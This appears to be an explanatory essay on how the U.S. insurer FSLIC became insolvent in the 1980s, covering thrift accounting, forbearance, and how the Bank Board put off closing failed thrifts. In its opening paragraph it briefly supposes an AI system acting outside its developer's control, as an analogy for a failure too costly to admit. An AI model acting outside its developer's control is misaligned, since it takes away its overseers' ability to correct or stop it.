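# FSLIC's insolvency and the problem of failures too costly to admit

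## Savings and loans, their insurer, and the cost of closing one

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) was the U.S. government agency that insured deposits at savings and loan associations from 1934 until Congress abolished it in 1989. In the early 1980s, several hundred of the associations it insured became insolvent. Closing them would have cost about four times what the insurance fund held. Supervisors left most of them open, and the losses grew until taxpayers had to pay. The episode is a well-documented example of a general problem in which the body that must declare a failure must also pay for the response and does not have the money. An AI company that finds one of its systems acting outside its control could face a similar problem if the proper response is expensive enough.

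### Long loans and short deposits

A savings and loan association, or thrift, took in savings deposits and lent the money as home mortgages. The first one opened in Pennsylvania in 1831, when banks did not lend on houses. As Robinson recounts in *Savings and Loan Crisis*, a group of would-be homeowners pooled their savings, lent the pool to a few members at a time, and lent again as the repayments came in. By 1980, almost 4,000 thrifts held about $600 billion in assets, including half of all American home mortgages.

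A thrift's mortgages had fixed interest rates for many years, while its depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. This worked as long as short-term interest rates stayed below long-term ones. Thrifts typically earned about 1.5 percentage points more on their loans than they paid for their funds, according to *The FSLIC Insurance Fund* (1983), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). They used that margin to cover running costs and build reserves.

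Interest rates then rose, with the average on six-month Treasury bills going from 7.6 percent in 1978 to 10.1 percent in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1981. Federal rules capped what thrifts could pay on ordinary deposits, so savers moved their money elsewhere or into new accounts that paid market rates. Passbook accounts and traditional time deposits fell from 95 percent of thrift deposits in June 1978 to 25 percent by December 1982. Thrifts' old mortgages still paid the old rates. In 1982 the average thrift paid 11.38 percent for its funds and earned about 10.80 percent on its loans and investments, before operating expenses. About four in five thrifts lost money in 1981 and again in the first half of 1982.

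The rise in rates also cut the price at which a thrift could sell its loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures commercial banks, and FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in its history of the decade, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent. A buyer who can earn more than 8 percent elsewhere will not give $100,000 for it. If the borrower pays only interest for ten years and then repays the whole sum, the price *P* that gives the buyer a yearly return of *r* is

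$$P=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{8{,}000}{(1+r)^t}+\frac{100{,}000}{(1+r)^{10}}$$

The formula gives $100,000 at a return of 8 percent and roughly $80,000, the marked-down value in the FDIC's example, at 11.5 percent. The loan has lost a fifth of its price even though the borrower has not missed a payment. Most thrift mortgages were in this position in 1982. Only 2.2 percent were delinquent at the end of the year, yet GAO observed that the industry as a whole would have had negative net worth if thrifts had valued their assets at market prices.

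### One agency to supervise and to pay

In 1932 Congress set up twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks to lend to thrifts, under a Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington. In 1933 it gave the Bank Board power to charter and regulate thrifts. In 1934 it created FSLIC to insure their deposits and put FSLIC under the Bank Board as well. By contrast, the FDIC, which insured commercial banks, was independent of the agency that chartered national banks.

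A chairman and two other members ran the Bank Board. They wrote the rules for thrifts, supervised them, appointed FSLIC's officers and had a legal duty to look after its fund. The same three people therefore decided when a federally chartered thrift had failed and were responsible for the money its failure would use up. The thrifts owned the regional Home Loan Banks, whose presidents acted as the Bank Board's supervisory agents, and the FDIC history describes a strong potential for conflicts of interest.

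### Three measures of net worth

Net worth is what an institution owns minus what it owes, and an institution with negative net worth is insolvent. Three ways of calculating a thrift's net worth were common in the 1980s, and the same thrift could be solvent by one and insolvent by another.

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the standards that American businesses follow in their public financial statements. Under GAAP, a thrift listed a mortgage at roughly the amount it had lent, so a fall in the mortgage's market price did not reduce the thrift's net worth until it sold the loan. A thrift that bought another could also record goodwill as an asset. If the purchased thrift had loans worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000, the buyer could record the $20,000 difference as goodwill, on the theory that it had acquired an established business with customers and branches.

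Tangible net worth is GAAP net worth minus goodwill and other intangible assets. It is the strictest of the three measures and the most useful to an insurer, because nobody can sell goodwill to repay depositors.

Regulatory accounting principles (RAP) were the Bank Board's own rules. In *Problems in Reporting by Depository Institutions*, Frederick Wolf (1986), who directed GAO's accounting division, reviewed them for a House subcommittee and objected that they improved the condition of thrifts only on paper. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over the loan's remaining term and list the part not yet charged as an asset. It could write up the value of its office buildings once. It could also count certificates that it had exchanged for FSLIC promissory notes. Wolf said the three measures had still produced about the same result in the first half of 1981.

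GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) counted 222 thrifts, with $63.5 billion in assets, that were insolvent under GAAP at the end of 1982. The FDIC history counts 415, with $220 billion in assets, that were insolvent when measured by tangible net worth. The second count is higher because it includes roughly 190 thrifts that had positive net worth under GAAP only because they counted goodwill and similar items. These were on average almost three times the size of the 222, as one would expect of thrifts that had been buying others.

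| Measure | What it counts | Net worth of the 222 thrifts, end of 1982 (percent of assets) | Insolvent thrifts, end of 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory (RAP) | GAAP net worth plus deferred losses, revalued offices and certificates | +1.18 | 71 |
| Generally accepted (GAAP) | Assets mostly at original cost, including goodwill | −3.37 | 434 |
| Tangible | GAAP net worth without goodwill and other intangibles | −7.48 | 695 |

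The net worth figures and the GAAP count come from GAO, and the other two counts come from the FDIC. GAO picked the 222 thrifts because they were insolvent under GAAP, so their net worth in the middle row is necessarily negative. Under the Bank Board's rules, shown in the top row, the same thrifts were solvent as a group. Deferred losses account for most of the difference between the top two rows, and goodwill accounts for the difference between the bottom two. Because the Bank Board based its enforcement actions on regulatory net worth, a thrift could lose all its tangible capital without giving its supervisors formal grounds to act.

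### What one closure costs

Resolution means ending a failed institution. The insurer either pays off the depositors or arranges a sale or merger and covers the shortfall. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million, all of it insured, and its loans would sell for $80 million. The insurer loses the $20 million difference, plus its expenses. However, the cash it needs on the day of the resolution depends on what happens to the loans.

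| How FSLIC resolves the thrift | Cash on the day | Later proceeds from loans | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the depositors and keeps all the loans | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Transfers the deposits to another thrift with loans worth $50 million, and keeps the rest | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Transfers the deposits and all the loans to another thrift | $20 million | none | $20 million |

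The option in the third row takes the least cash, but it requires a healthy thrift that wants the whole portfolio. When FSLIC kept the loans, it had to find buyers for them over months or years. The price fell if it hurried or if other holders were selling at the same time. Until the loans sold, FSLIC could not use the money tied up in them to pay for the next closure.

FSLIC's experience in the first half of 1981 was close to the middle row. It dealt with nine thrifts with combined assets of $1.6 billion and put up about $930 million in cash, or 58 percent of those assets. About $560 million of the cash bought assets from the thrifts, and the rest went out as loans and contributions. GAO expected the final cost, after FSLIC sold what it had acquired, to be about $350 million in present value, or 22 percent of the thrifts' assets. The cash outlay was therefore more than two and a half times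 the expected loss. GAO calculated that without new money, FSLIC could handle only $12 billion to $15 billion worth of insolvent thrifts in this way.

Closing a thrift also changed who bore the loss and when it was recorded. While the thrift stayed open, its books could show the loans at $100 million or more, and the $20 million loss didn't appear in any accounts. Once FSLIC took over the loans and sold them, the $20 million became an expense of the insurance fund.

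### Closing all of them

In the 45 years before 1980, FSLIC had dealt with 143 failures at a total cost of $306 million. From 1980 to 1982 it dealt with 118 at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion, and at the end of 1982, 415 thrifts without tangible net worth were still open. Its reserves were $6.3 billion, a little over 1 percent of the deposits in the thrifts it insured.

The usual estimate of the cost of closing the 415 in early 1983 is about $25 billion, four times FSLIC's reserves. It comes from the 1993 report of a national commission that Congress set up to study the crisis. (The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, according to a GAO estimate cited in the FDIC history.) Robinson makes the same comparison but dates the estimate to 1983. The FDIC history, which cites the commission's report by page, is more reliable here. The date matters because an estimate made ten years later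 is not evidence that the Bank Board had that figure at the time.

The published total rests on the commission's assumption, not a measurement, that the insolvent thrifts' liabilities exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. Ten percent of their $220 billion in assets is $22 billion, which does not quite match the published total. But the conclusion holds even if the assumption is well off, because FSLIC had $6.3 billion and could have absorbed the losses of all 415 thrifts only if the average shortfall had been under 3 percent of assets. At 5 percent, the cost would have been $11 billion. At 22 percent, the figure for the nine thrifts closed in 1981, it would have been about $48 billion, which is probably too high because those nine may well have been worse than the average thrift.

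FSLIC had other sources of money, though not on this scale. Premiums and interest on its investments brought in about $1 billion a year, and it could borrow $750 million from the Treasury. It could also raise premiums and borrow from the Home Loan Banks, but the thrifts paid the premiums and owned the banks, and most thrifts were losing money. All these sums concern only the loss. To pay out cash at the rate of early 1981, FSLIC would have needed well over $100 billion before it sold the loans.

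### Waiting for rates to fall

Forbearance is a supervisor's decision to leave open an institution that breaks the capital rules or is insolvent. The Bank Board practised it on a large scale from the start of the 1980s. It lowered the net worth a thrift had to hold from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982, while the looser accounting rules helped more thrifts meet the lower requirement.

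The first justification for waiting was that the trouble would pass. High interest rates had caused the losses, and rates move in cycles. When they fell, thrifts would pay less for deposits and their mortgages would regain their value. The thrifts' trade association said in 1981 that the industry would return to profit once rates fell to more reasonable levels. The Cato Institute quoted this claim in order to reject it, but many officials similarly thought the insolvencies existed only on paper. In 1987, GAO still called the decision to wait "not unreasonable" given the problems of 1982.

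An insolvent thrift could stay open partly because it did not run out of cash. Most depositors left their interest in their accounts, so the thrift recorded an expense without paying out any money, and borrowers kept making their repayments. In 1981 the industry lost about $5 billion but still had a positive cash flow of about $73 billion. An ordinary company that keeps losing money eventually misses a payment, and its creditors take action to recover what they are owed. Depositors with a government guarantee had little reason to act, so a thrift could operate for years after its net worth was gone unless a supervisor stepped in.

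The Bank Board's researchers had modeled how interest rates would affect thrifts' earnings in 1983 and 1984, and the potential losses were much larger than the potential gains. If short-term rates averaged about 8.2 percent, thrifts would earn $3.4 billion over the two years. At a steady 9.5 percent, they would lose $1 billion. At 13.5 percent, they would lose $27.6 billion, and the industry's total net worth would be negative even on the thrifts' own books.

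Six-month Treasury bill rates did fall, from about 13 percent in August 1982 to about 8 percent by the end of the year, and in the last two months of 1982 the industry made its first profit in more than eighteen months. The hope behind forbearance was therefore reasonable about rates, but less so about solvency. The industry as a whole was profitable in 1983, yet the number of thrifts with negative tangible net worth rose that year from 415 to 515. Lower rates slow a thrift's losses by making its deposits cheaper, and they raise the price of its mortgages, but they do not give back the money it has already lost.

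GAO's definition of forbearance includes a second motive besides the hope of recovery, the wish to postpone spending the insurance fund's reserves on failed thrifts. In 1982 both motives favored leaving a thrift open, so the Bank Board could do so without deciding which one it was acting on.

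## How the insurance fund stayed solvent on its own books until 1986

Closing every insolvent thrift at the end of 1982 would have cost about four times FSLIC's reserves, but FSLIC's accounts did not show the shortfall. FSLIC reported reserves of $6.5 billion for 1980, $6.3 billion for 1982 and $4.6 billion for 1985, and first reported a deficit for 1986. For most of this period it recorded the cost of a failed thrift only after the Bank Board had decided to act on it, so the accounts left out the cost of insolvent thrifts that the Board was leaving open.

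### The two reserves

An insurance fund's reserves are its assets minus its liabilities, calculated the same way as a thrift's net worth. FSLIC's primary reserve was the running total of its profits and losses since 1934. Its secondary reserve came from premiums that thrifts had paid in advance. Garcia collected the figures for both reserves from GAO's audits in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One* (1988). She directed an economic analysis group at GAO but wrote the article in her own name. The last two columns show her counts of thrifts that were insolvent under GAAP.

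| End of year | Primary reserve ($ billion) | Secondary reserve ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.67 | 0.79 | 6.46 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 1981 | 5.70 | 0.60 | 6.30 | 53 | 11.8 |
| 1982 | 5.69 | 0.61 | 6.30 | 222 | 63.5 |
| 1983 | 5.76 | 0.66 | 6.42 | 281 | 77.8 |
| 1984 | 4.89 | 0.72 | 5.61 | 434 | 101.6 |
| 1985 | 3.78 | 0.77 | 4.55 | 449 | 112.9 |

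Between 1980 and 1983, the number of insolvent thrifts rose from 16 to 281, while FSLIC's total reserves hardly changed. That October, GAO (1983) credited FSLIC's managers with "a fairly stable level of fund reserves."

The secondary reserve dated from the early 1960s, when FSLIC's reserves were falling and Congress required thrifts to prepay some of their premiums. The requirement ended in the 1970s, but some of the prepayments stayed with FSLIC and earned interest. FSLIC could use this money to absorb losses or pay it back to the thrifts, depending on its financial condition. The thrifts that had prepaid therefore listed their shares as assets, while FSLIC counted the same money, $774 million at the end of 1985, in its reserves.

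Suppose a thrift has $100 million in assets, including $500,000 of prepaid premiums, and owes $98 million, so its net worth is $2 million. If FSLIC uses up the secondary reserve, the thrift can no longer expect to get the $500,000 back and must remove it from its assets. Its liabilities stay the same, so its net worth falls to $1.5 million. No cash changes hands, and FSLIC's total reserves stay the same because the money only moves from the secondary reserve to the primary one.

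FSLIC's losses for 1986 exceeded all its reserves, so in May 1987 it transferred the secondary reserve, by then $824 million with interest, to the primary reserve. Thrifts across the industry had to write off their prepaid premiums, and GAO attributed $823 million of the industry's second-quarter losses to the write-off. An industry representative called the move confiscation. The Bank Board chairman's chief of staff, Shannon Fairbanks, replied that GAO's auditors had forced the decision because FSLIC faced $10.5 billion in future losses, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

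The write-off hurt FSLIC indirectly by reducing the net worth of the thrifts it insured. Garcia notes that it made things worse for some thrifts that were already in trouble. The August 1987 law that refinanced FSLIC partly reversed the write-off. Each year, thrifts could deduct 20 percent of the remaining balance of their lost prepayments from future special assessments, an extra premium that FSLIC had been charging since 1985. FSLIC had used the $824 million to reduce its 1986 deficit, and it would now collect less from the thrifts in later years.

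### When a failure became an expense

The secondary reserve was small next to the cost of the thrifts that had failed but were still open. For an insurer, that cost is a contingent liability, one it must pay if a foreseeable event happens. Under American accounting rules, an organization records a contingent liability as an expense once the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. Until then, it may disclose the risk in a note, but the risk does not reduce its net worth.

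According to GAO's *Financial Audit* (1986), which covers the accounts for 1984 and 1985, FSLIC considered it "impracticable" before 1985 to estimate the cost of troubled thrifts that would probably need its help. It made a provision, an expense recorded in advance for an expected loss, only when the Bank Board approved assistance to a particular thrift.

The thrift in the earlier example owes its depositors $100 million and has loans worth $80 million. If the Bank Board closes it immediately, FSLIC records a $20 million expense. If the Bank Board leaves it open and it loses another $10 million over the next two years, FSLIC records no expense in either year, then records the full $30 million at once when the Bank Board finally acts.

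FSLIC had some reason to call the cost impracticable to estimate, because not every insolvent thrift would need the fund's money. Of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982, 145 were still operating four years later, and 65 of those had become solvent again. The cost of the others depended on the quality of their loans, on whether the law would let companies from other states buy them, and on interest rates, which nobody could predict well. GAO cited the same uncertainties in 1986 to explain why nobody could estimate future losses more precisely.

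These reasons justify a wide range of estimates, but not an estimate of zero. An insurer with several hundred similar cases can estimate their total cost without knowing which will recover, much as a fire insurer can set aside money without knowing which houses will burn. When FSLIC did start making estimates, it used information it had been collecting for years on its past losses and the thrifts' financial condition.

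Even a crude calculation would have shown that FSLIC's reserves at the end of 1984 were too small to close all the thrifts that were insolvent under GAAP. FSLIC reported reserves of $5.6 billion, which would have covered an average loss of 5.5 percent of those thrifts' assets. Its actual average cost that year was 14.7 percent, according to figures that Garcia took from the Bank Board. At that rate, closing them all would have cost about $15 billion. Some of those thrifts would have recovered, but the reserves would have covered the rest only if about two-thirds had done so.

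Economists who use market values date the fund's insolvency even earlier. In *The Cost of Buying Time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland article, Thomson (1993) places it in the early 1980s. He cites economist Edward Kane's estimate that the cleanup cost had reached $100 billion by 1982. Interest rates were high for most of that year, so much of the loss probably disappeared when they fell. But even a tenth of Kane's figure would have been more than FSLIC had.

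### The first liability for open thrifts

In its accounts for 1985, which GAO published in July 1986, FSLIC for the first time recorded a liability for troubled thrifts that it had not yet agreed to assist. It put the amount at $1.56 billion. GAO agreed with the change in method.

That entry accounts for all of FSLIC's reported 1985 loss of $1.10 billion. Without it, FSLIC would have reported a profit of about $450 million, helped by the $1.01 billion it collected that year from the new special assessment. Its reserves would have risen from $5.6 billion to $6.1 billion in a year when the number of insolvent thrifts also rose.

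Most of the $1.56 billion probably came from losses in earlier years that FSLIC was counting for the first time. There were 434 insolvent thrifts at the start of 1985 and 449 at the end, so few of the insolvencies were new. An organization that makes this kind of accounting change normally has to recalculate the previous year's accounts, so that readers can see what belongs to which year. FSLIC said this was impractical and charged the whole amount to 1985.

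Old losses also came from thrifts FSLIC had already dealt with. In 1984 it took on $1.3 billion of assets from three large thrifts that failed that year, and GAO qualified its opinion on the 1984 accounts because the value of those assets was uncertain. FSLIC charged the expected loss on them to its 1985 accounts.

The new liability covered only losses that FSLIC expected in the near term. In the same audit, GAO reported FSLIC's estimate that more than 200 thrifts would need assistance over the next several years, at a cost of $16 billion to $22 billion. The balance sheet included less than a tenth of the $16 billion. If FSLIC had recorded two-fifths of it, it would have had no reserves left.

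GAO nevertheless concluded that the accounts presented FSLIC's position fairly. It wrote that the reserves were meant to cover losses FSLIC had not yet recorded, although at $4.6 billion they were much too small to do so. When the accounts came out, Congress was still considering a bill to put more money into the fund. FSLIC said that the bill, together with its existing power to borrow, would give it enough to help troubled thrifts.

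### From a surplus to a deficit for the same date

The Bank Board reported that FSLIC had reserves of $1.9 billion at the end of 1986. Early in 1987, GAO warned that FSLIC might have a negative net worth of more than $3 billion. GAO finished its audit that May and put the figure at minus $6.3 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *An audit found FSLIC ended 1986 with a deficit* attributed most of the difference to the accounting treatment of contingent liabilities for 60 ailing thrifts that FSLIC was supporting.

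The final accounts in GAO's *Financial Audit* (1988) account for most of the gap. FSLIC had a primary reserve of $3.8 billion at the start of 1986. Its expenses that year exceeded its income by about $2.0 billion, before any addition to the liability for open thrifts. That would have left $1.8 billion, close to the Bank Board's figure. Adding $8.9 billion to the liability lowers the reserve to minus $7.2 billion, and transferring in the secondary reserve raises it to minus $6.3 billion. The Bank Board and GAO disagreed about how much of the cost of open thrifts to count, but they apparently agreed about most of FSLIC's other assets and debts.

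The next table condenses FSLIC's balance sheets for three years, with amounts rounded.

| End of year, $ billion | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments | 6.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Claims on the assets of closed thrifts | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Capital certificates from weak thrifts | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Other assets | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total assets** | **10.5** | **10.9** | **10.5** |
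| Notes and other debts | 4.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Liability for failed thrifts still open | 1.6 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| **Reserves** | **4.6** | **−6.3** | **−13.7** |
| Reserves without the liability for open thrifts | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Total assets were almost the same in all three years, but they became less liquid. Cash and investments fell by nearly half, while FSLIC's claims on closed thrifts, which would pay out only as it sold their loans and property, quadrupled. The certificates were weaker still, because the thrifts that issued them had to pay only if they became profitable and rebuilt their net worth. FSLIC had acquired the certificates in exchange for its own promissory notes, so each exchange added an asset and an equal debt and left its reserves unchanged. By the end of 1987, it expected to lose 60 percent of what it had paid for the income capital certificates, the larger of the two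 types it held.

The bottom row shows what FSLIC would have reported under its old method. It would have stayed solvent on paper through the end of 1987, with $3.7 billion in reserves, while more than 500 insolvent thrifts were open. About $1.2 billion of those reserves would have been new capital from the refinancing law. FSLIC therefore reported insolvency only because of the decision to count thrifts that had failed but not yet closed.

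Reserves fell by $10.9 billion in 1986, and $8.9 billion of that was the addition to the liability. Much of this again seems to have been losses from earlier years. The number of thrifts insolvent under GAAP rose only from 449 to about 460 during the year, while FSLIC's caseload, the failed thrifts for which it had accepted responsibility, went from 93 to 183. So FSLIC was mostly taking responsibility for thrifts that were already insolvent. The liability also rose almost sevenfold while the caseload only doubled, which suggests that FSLIC raised its estimates for thrifts it already knew about. Some of the increase reflected further losses in 1986, but the published accounts do not separate them.

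The other $2.0 billion came mainly from thrifts that FSLIC had closed or helped to sell. FSLIC set aside $3.2 billion for losses on its claims against closed thrifts and $0.9 billion for aid to buyers. Its premiums and interest covered only part of these costs. The expenses were new to the fund, though many of the thrifts had probably been losing money for years before FSLIC acted.

### Deeper losses in 1987

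In 1987 the reserves fell by another $7.4 billion, to minus $13.7 billion. The fund lost $8.6 billion that year, and $1.2 billion of new capital offset part of the loss. FSLIC added $6.9 billion to the liability for open thrifts and recorded $3.5 billion in costs for thrifts it had already closed or assisted.

More of this was new loss. The caseload grew only from 183 thrifts to 205, and their total assets fell from $55.1 billion to $52.1 billion, but their combined tangible net worth went from minus $8.2 billion to minus $14.6 billion. This $6.4 billion drop is close to the $6.9 billion that FSLIC added to its liability. Many of the same thrifts were in the caseload in both years, and they were now much more deeply insolvent. Some of this loss may also have been older, because a thrift that wrote down a bad loan in 1987 might have made it several years earlier.

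FSLIC's new method still left out many failed thrifts. The $17.4 billion liability covered the 205 thrifts in its caseload and several others in the Southwest that it expected to deal with in 1988. Almost 300 more, with $88 billion in assets, were insolvent under GAAP, and FSLIC recorded nothing for them. Under the old method, a failed thrift became an expense when the Bank Board approved assistance. Under the new one, it usually became an expense earlier, when FSLIC accepted responsibility for it. The timing under both methods depended on a decision by the organization that would have to pay.

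### The dispute over the remaining thrifts

FSLIC estimated that the 300 thrifts outside its caseload would cost at least $5.3 billion, the amount by which their liabilities exceeded their tangible assets. Adding the $17.4 billion already on its balance sheet brought the total to $22.7 billion. GAO estimated that the 300 would cost between $9 billion and $19 billion, for a total of $26 billion to $36 billion. Newspapers compared the top of GAO's range with FSLIC's minimum. In May 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *S&L Insurer May Need U.S. Bailout, GAO Says* compared $36 billion with $22 billion.

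GAO based its range on what earlier cases had cost. Over the previous three years, liquidating or merging a thrift had cost FSLIC almost 70 percent more than the thrift's reported shortfall. Adding 70 percent to $5.3 billion gives $9 billion. FSLIC's costs had also exceeded 20 percent of a thrift's assets, and 20 percent of $88 billion is $17.6 billion, a little below GAO's upper figure. GAO added that FSLIC would probably not get to these thrifts for several years, and that they would keep losing money until then.

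FSLIC's estimates were lower because it expected to sell or merge nearly all the failed thrifts, which usually cost less than liquidating them, and to deal with most of the problem cases within two years. It also assumed that interest rates would stay favorable and that almost no new cases would appear in the next ten years. GAO called these assumptions "relatively optimistic" and pointed out that nearly a third of FSLIC's resolutions in the previous five years had been liquidations.

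None of the disputed cost appeared on the balance sheet. If FSLIC had recorded GAO's estimate for the 300 thrifts, its deficit at the end of 1987 would have been between $23 billion and $33 billion. GAO still accepted the accounts as fair, with the caveat that Congress might well need to provide more help. Bert Ely, a savings industry consultant, told the Senate Banking Committee at the time that losses could reach $64 billion, well above even GAO's upper estimate.

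### What the 1988 resolutions cost

In 1988 FSLIC began dealing with many more failed thrifts, so its cost estimates could be compared with actual deals. By the end of August it had dealt with 101 thrifts at a reported cost of $16.2 billion, about twice the $8.2 billion it had estimated for them in its 1987 accounts. The 18 liquidations cost 35 percent more than estimated and the 83 mergers and acquisitions cost 114 percent more, according to *The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation's Use of Notes* (Wolf 1988). Almost half the total overrun came from one transaction involving eight thrifts, which cost $6.2 billion instead of the expected $2.5 billion.

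Officials gave three explanations. The first was that the thrifts had lost more money between the estimate and the deal. The second was that the thrifts' loans were so poor that buyers wanted additional guarantees. This mostly reflects losses that were already in the loans and that FSLIC had underestimated. The third was that FSLIC had liquidated some thrifts instead of continuing to look for buyers, because the high interest they paid on deposits was raising costs for the rest of the industry.

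These overruns partly support FSLIC's old claim that the costs were hard to estimate, but it mostly underestimated them. Very little of the $8 billion overrun came from small misjudgments that more cautious estimates elsewhere could have offset.

By the autumn, GAO reported that FSLIC's actions in 1988 had cost $20.2 billion and that 497 insolvent thrifts, with a combined net worth of about minus $26 billion, were still open. According to a summary of GAO's *Financial Condition and Proposed Reforms*, GAO told Congress in March 1989 that FSLIC's deficit had at least quadrupled from $14 billion, which implies at least $56 billion. The FDIC history gives a figure of $75 billion for the end of 1988. GAO published its audit of the 1988 accounts on October 31, 1989, after Congress had abolished FSLIC.

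Going by the $75 billion figure, reserves fell by about $61 billion in 1988, and new losses at insolvent thrifts probably explain less than a third of that. In its October testimony, GAO put those losses at about $8.7 billion, apparently for the first half of the year. At that rate, they would reach roughly $17 billion for the full year. Thrifts that GAO had already identified as insolvent but FSLIC had left off its balance sheet could account for another $9 billion to $19 billion. Most of the remaining $25 billion to $35 billion probably came from higher cost estimates for thrifts that had failed before 1988, since the deals FSLIC completed that year had cost about twice what it expected.

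## What FSLIC did instead of paying for closures

As the number of insolvent thrifts grew in the 1980s, the Bank Board resolved fewer of them. GAO counted 213 resolutions in 1982, 70 in 1983 and 39 in 1984, while the number of thrifts insolvent under GAAP nearly doubled. FSLIC and the Bank Board handled most of the rest with accounting concessions, promissory notes, new managers and guarantees, which took little cash at the time.

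### The resolution counts

| Year | Liquidations | Mergers with FSLIC money | Mergers without FSLIC money | Total | Insolvent thrifts at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1 | 46 | 166 | 213 | 222 |
| 1983 | 6 | 33 | 31 | 70 | 281 |
| 1984 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 39 | 434 |
| 1986 | 21 | 22 | 4 | 47 | 445 (September) |

Mergers that cost FSLIC nothing accounted for 153 of the 174-resolution decline from 1982 to 1984. Resolutions that used FSLIC's money also fell, from 47 to 26. Liquidations rose, but GAO suggested that FSLIC was conserving its reserves by liquidating only the thrifts on which it had to act.

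GAO gives two totals for 1986, 43 in its text and 47 in its table. The 43 leaves out four mergers done without FSLIC money. GAO's totals for earlier years include such mergers, so 47 is the comparable number. Even 47 may be too high, because FSLIC put twelve thrifts into liquidating receivership that year and then turned them into new thrifts under managers it had chosen. The 21 liquidations seem to include those twelve. If they do, the Bank Board ended only 35 failed thrifts in 1986.

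The FDIC's figures are higher. It counts 257 failures and unassisted mergers in 1982, 85 in 1983 and 40 in 1984, so the decline is just as steep. Its total for 1986 is 70, perhaps because it includes some thrifts that FSLIC kept open under new managers.

### Mergers that cost FSLIC nothing

In a supervisory merger, the Bank Board made a weak thrift merge with a stronger one, usually without financial help. The buyer took on loans worth less than the deposits that came with them, so it needed an incentive to agree. In July 1982 the Bank Board created one by changing how buyers accounted for goodwill.

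In the earlier example, the buyer records $20,000 of goodwill because the failed thrift's $100,000 mortgage is worth only $80,000. The borrower will still repay the full $100,000, so the buyer reports the $20,000 discount as income over the life of the mortgage, usually about ten years. It must also write off the goodwill as an expense. The old rule spread this expense over ten years, so $2,000 of income and $2,000 of expense canceled out every year. The new rule allowed up to 40 years, which cut the yearly expense to as little as $500. The buyer could then report an extra $1,500 of profit in each of the first ten years, followed by a $500 loss in each of the next 30.

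FSLIC paid nothing and had one fewer failed thrift to deal with, but the shortfall passed to the merged thrift, which FSLIC also insured. According to the FDIC, thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the industry's regulatory capital.

The method worked only if a healthy thrift was willing to buy and borrowers kept paying. In 1982 most failed thrifts had sound mortgages at low interest rates. By 1987, Bank Board officials were telling GAO that bad assets caused virtually all the remaining problems. A buyer cannot report a discount as future income if the borrower will never repay the loan. That probably explains much of the fall in supervisory mergers from 166 in 1982 to four in 1986.

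The government also faced a later bill for these mergers. In 1989 Congress gave thrifts five years to stop counting this goodwill as capital, which quickly pushed some buyers into insolvency or close to it. Many sued, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for three of them.

### Certificates, exemptions and guaranteed loans

From September 1981, FSLIC could also raise a thrift's regulatory capital by buying income capital certificates from it, usually with promissory notes. In 1982 Congress added a similar program of net worth certificates for thrifts whose net worth was below 3 percent. Suppose a thrift owes $100 million and has a net worth of $1 million, when the rules require $3 million. FSLIC gives it a $2 million note, and the thrift gives FSLIC a $2 million certificate. The thrift counts the note as an asset and the certificate as capital, so its regulatory net worth becomes $3 million.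 No cash has changed hands and the thrift's loans are no better, but FSLIC no longer has to take the thrift over.

If the thrift failed anyway, its certificate was worth little and FSLIC still had to honor the note. Honoring the note added little to FSLIC's loss, because the $2 million had reduced the shortfall FSLIC had to cover for depositors. The added cost came from the thrift's further losses while the certificate kept it open.

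Certificates were well known but small. Among the 222 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982, they peaked at 0.71 percent of assets, while goodwill reached 6.31 percent and deferred losses 3.86 percent. The FDIC's own certificate program for savings banks had better results, which the national commission on the crisis attributed partly to the FDIC's limits on growth and its more sparing use of other accounting devices. This suggests that the certificates did less harm than letting insolvent thrifts grow.

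By 1987 the Bank Board had moved from adding to thrifts' reported capital to exempting some thrifts from the capital requirement. A policy announced on February 25 kept the 3 percent minimum in force, but said the Board was "unlikely to take administrative action" against some thrifts that fell below it. A thrift could apply for this treatment if it was well managed, had regulatory capital of at least 0.5 percent, and owed its trouble largely to a depressed industry such as energy or farming. It had to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and could assume the Board had approved its request unless told otherwise. The Board could also make exceptions for thrifts below 0.5 percent.

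The new policy was more open than the old one because it left a thrift's accounts unchanged, so the weakness stayed visible. However, eligibility still depended partly on regulatory capital. In September 1986, 208 thrifts that were insolvent under GAAP had regulatory capital above 0.5 percent, so they could have qualified if they met the other conditions.

An insolvent thrift also needed cash whenever depositors withdrew their money. It could borrow from its regional Home Loan Bank, and if it had too little collateral, FSLIC could guarantee the loan. FSLIC paid nothing unless the thrift defaulted. These loans kept a run from forcing an immediate closure, and their rates were lower than the thrift would have paid elsewhere. By September 1986, thrifts that had been insolvent since 1982 were funding 11.3 percent of their assets with Home Loan Bank loans, compared with 8 percent for the whole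 industry.

### New managers for thrifts that stayed open

In 1985 FSLIC began the Management Consignment Program. Under the program, FSLIC took legal control of failed thrifts, replaced their managers, and kept them running until it could find buyers or afford to liquidate them. It placed 29 more thrifts in the program in 1986. GAO did not count these placements as resolutions because the thrifts were generally still insolvent and losing money.

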